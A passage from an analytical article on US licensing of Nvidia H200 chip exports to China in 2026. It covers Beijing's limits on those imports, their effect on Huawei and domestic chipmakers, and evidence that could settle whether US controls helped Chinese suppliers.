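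ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong. Hong Kong can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 600,000 H200s would need 0.9 to 1.2 gigawatts.

| Stage | Chips | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD requested US licences | 3.4 million | 100% |
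| The US approved | 880,000 | 26% |
| H200s reached Hong Kong or the mainland | About 700,000 | 21% |
| Beijing's reported limit for H200s | Under 200,000 | Under 6% |
| H200s entered the mainland with approval | About 100,000 | 3% |

The last figure is the rough estimate given earlier. AsiaOne reports that small quantities also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Washington had refused or not yet approved three-quarters of the requested chips, and Beijing then held back most of the rest. But the number requested probably overstates what Chinese companies would have bought. At $25,000 each, the 3.4 million requested chips would cost $85 billion, well above the roughly $50 billion that Bernstein's figures imply Chinese buyers wanted to spend on all AI chips in 2026. Several distributors may have applied to supply the same buyer.

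When Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November, it said it had no current plans to resume them. It also left the sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Beijing's block would be reason enough to stop, but Nvidia was also under pressure in the US. Brian Mast, the House committee's chairman, said Nvidia's licence applications had named two companies he suspected of being smuggling fronts. Nvidia said its shipments were legal and authorised by the US government.

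Chinese companies still order American hardware. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Chinese vendors together shipped only about 2.3 million AI chips in the year to June 2026.

Those orders alone could reverse the rise in the domestic share. If all 3 million cards arrived within a year, IDC counted them, and every vendor's other shipments continued at the pace of early 2026, the domestic share would fall from 62% to 36% with no drop in Chinese production. Beijing could also block these cards, as it did the RTX 6000D.

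Nvidia's accounts are further evidence of China's continued dependence. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of the company's revenue. If that figure is for the quarter to October, these customers spent more than $10 billion, over four times Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China. The rest could include graphics cards and chips for data centres abroad.

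### Computing power now or security later

Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, calls Beijing's policy "a giant bet" that domestic technology can compete and that AI development won't suffer. China gives up some computing power now to be less vulnerable later.

The H200s in Hong Kong have about 68% as much computing power as Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. If ten buyers split them equally, each would get 60,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about eight months with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The same run would take four years on the roughly 10,000 chips that several companies actually received.

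IFP estimated that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as the best American ones for about 50% more money. It also found that past generations of AI chips were used for frontier training for roughly four years. If H200s follow that pattern, one that sits in a warehouse for a year loses about a quarter of its useful life for frontier training.

Labs and internet companies pay most of this premium, and local governments that subsidise electricity pay a little of it. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. A company as large as ByteDance can pay that or rent chips abroad where US rules still allow it. Start-ups have less money and fewer alternatives.

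Huawei, Cambricon and their manufacturers benefit directly because they get more customers and can charge higher prices. Protection against a cut-off benefits the whole country, but no single company has much reason to pay for it, which helps explain why Beijing has to push companies into buying Chinese chips.

Reserving H200s for training is a sensible way to limit the drawbacks of using Chinese chips, since they are better substitutes in inference than in training. But it leaves frontier training dependent on American chips, and a cut-off would probably do the most damage there.

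The insurance is worth more if a cut-off is likely. The US government has given China good reason to expect one by repeatedly changing the rules on which chips Nvidia may sell there.

Beijing's refusal of so many H200s in 2026 is harder to explain. If Chinese vendors were selling nearly everything they made, importing 600,000 more chips would probably have taken few sales from them that year. Beijing may have been protecting the vendors' future market, or it may have worried that developers would stay with Nvidia's software instead of moving to Huawei's. It could also have been bargaining for something better.

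### Did US controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, has long argued that the controls gave Huawei a $50 billion market. In *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants".

The argument is that customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Huawei then earns money for research, and its customers' engineers find and fix faults in its software. Each generation of chips becomes easier to sell, until Nvidia couldn't win the market back even if the US government allowed it to sell there.

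The timing only partly supports this argument. In 2023, the year after the first controls, Chinese vendors had only 17% to 20% of the market by revenue, because Nvidia kept selling chips designed to comply with the rules. Nvidia's steepest losses came after April 2025, when Washington stopped H20 sales and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them.

McGuire and IFP reply that American chips would add to China's scarce supply rather than replace Chinese chips. IFP also argues that Beijing would use procurement rules and import restrictions to guarantee demand for domestic chips, whatever Washington did.

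They are concerned about how much computing power the sales would add. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. IFP estimated that unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in new computing power from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times.

Events in 2026 support much of their case. American sellers applied to export 3.4 million chips, so McGuire's 3 million was a realistic guess at what they hoped to sell. H200 server prices tripled, which suggests that Huawei's chips were not good enough or plentiful enough to replace the H200. Beijing protected its chipmakers after Washington relaxed the rules, which is evidence against the idea that American controls alone had shut Nvidia out.

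But both analyses expected Beijing to be more willing to accept American chips than it has been. IFP wrote in December 2025 that China had placed no restrictions on chips as advanced as the H200, and that its companies would want to buy a lot of them. The companies did want them, but Beijing stopped most of the imports. McGuire called China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The US then offered better chips, and Beijing blocked most of those too. It may still be bargaining, perhaps for Nvidia's Blackwells or for chipmaking equipment. But it has held out through months of soaring prices, so a real preference for domestic suppliers looks more likely.

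Beijing limited the imports itself, so the danger that McGuire and IFP described was smaller in practice. This weakens the argument that allowing H200 sales would quickly transform China's computing power. The sales may still have been harmful, since Beijing could admit the chips whenever it wanted.

Huang's supporters could answer that Washington relaxed the rules too late. The Associated Press reported that by the time Huang won permission to sell H200s, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese chips. On this view, because of the earlier controls, Beijing already considered American supply unreliable and Huawei already had the customers it needed to improve. The events of 2026 cannot rule this out, because nobody can observe what China would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips from 2022 onwards.

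Huang and McGuire also disagree partly because they are talking about different controls. Huang is complaining about restrictions on finished chips, which give Huawei customers. McGuire's confidence that Huawei can't catch up rests heavily on restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which limit what Huawei can make. The US could in principle loosen either set of restrictions and keep the other.

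The controls could reduce China's computing power in 2026 but increase its chip production in 2030. American sales would have displaced few Chinese chips in 2026, but chipmakers decide years ahead how much to invest, and they invest more when they expect a protected market.

### What evidence would separate the views

Better evidence would come from cases in which only one government's policy changes, or in which Chinese companies are free to choose:

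- **Beijing admits the H200s.** If Huawei's shipments and order book hold up and only grey-market prices fall, American chips add to the total, as McGuire and IFP expect. If companies cancel Huawei orders, Huang is right that the two compete. Huawei's prices alone would settle little, because they could fall in either case.

- **The RTX Pro 5500s arrive.** This may be the better test, because these weaker cards would probably compete with Chinese chips for inference, where Chinese suppliers are strongest. Unsold Chinese inference chips would be evidence of displacement.

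- **Chipmakers' investment plans become public.** If SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT had planned their expansions before the relevant US controls, Beijing's own goals probably drove them. A jump in investment soon after each control would support Huang. Company filings and dated equipment orders would be more useful here than market shares, which respond to both governments at once.

- **Chinese suppliers gain ground in products that the US barely restricts.** Beijing also promotes domestic suppliers of ordinary server processors and memory. If their shares rose as fast as those of AI chip companies, Beijing's policy would be enough to explain most of the rise. A much faster rise in AI chips would suggest that the US controls added to it, although surging demand for AI would complicate the comparison.

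- **Chinese companies choose chips for data centres abroad.** Beijing's import approvals don't apply there, and until November 2026 US rules left Chinese companies largely free to rent Nvidia's chips. Their largest known overseas projects use Nvidia hardware. If they began to choose Huawei's chips abroad while Nvidia's were still available, it would be strong evidence that Huawei could hold its market at home without protection.
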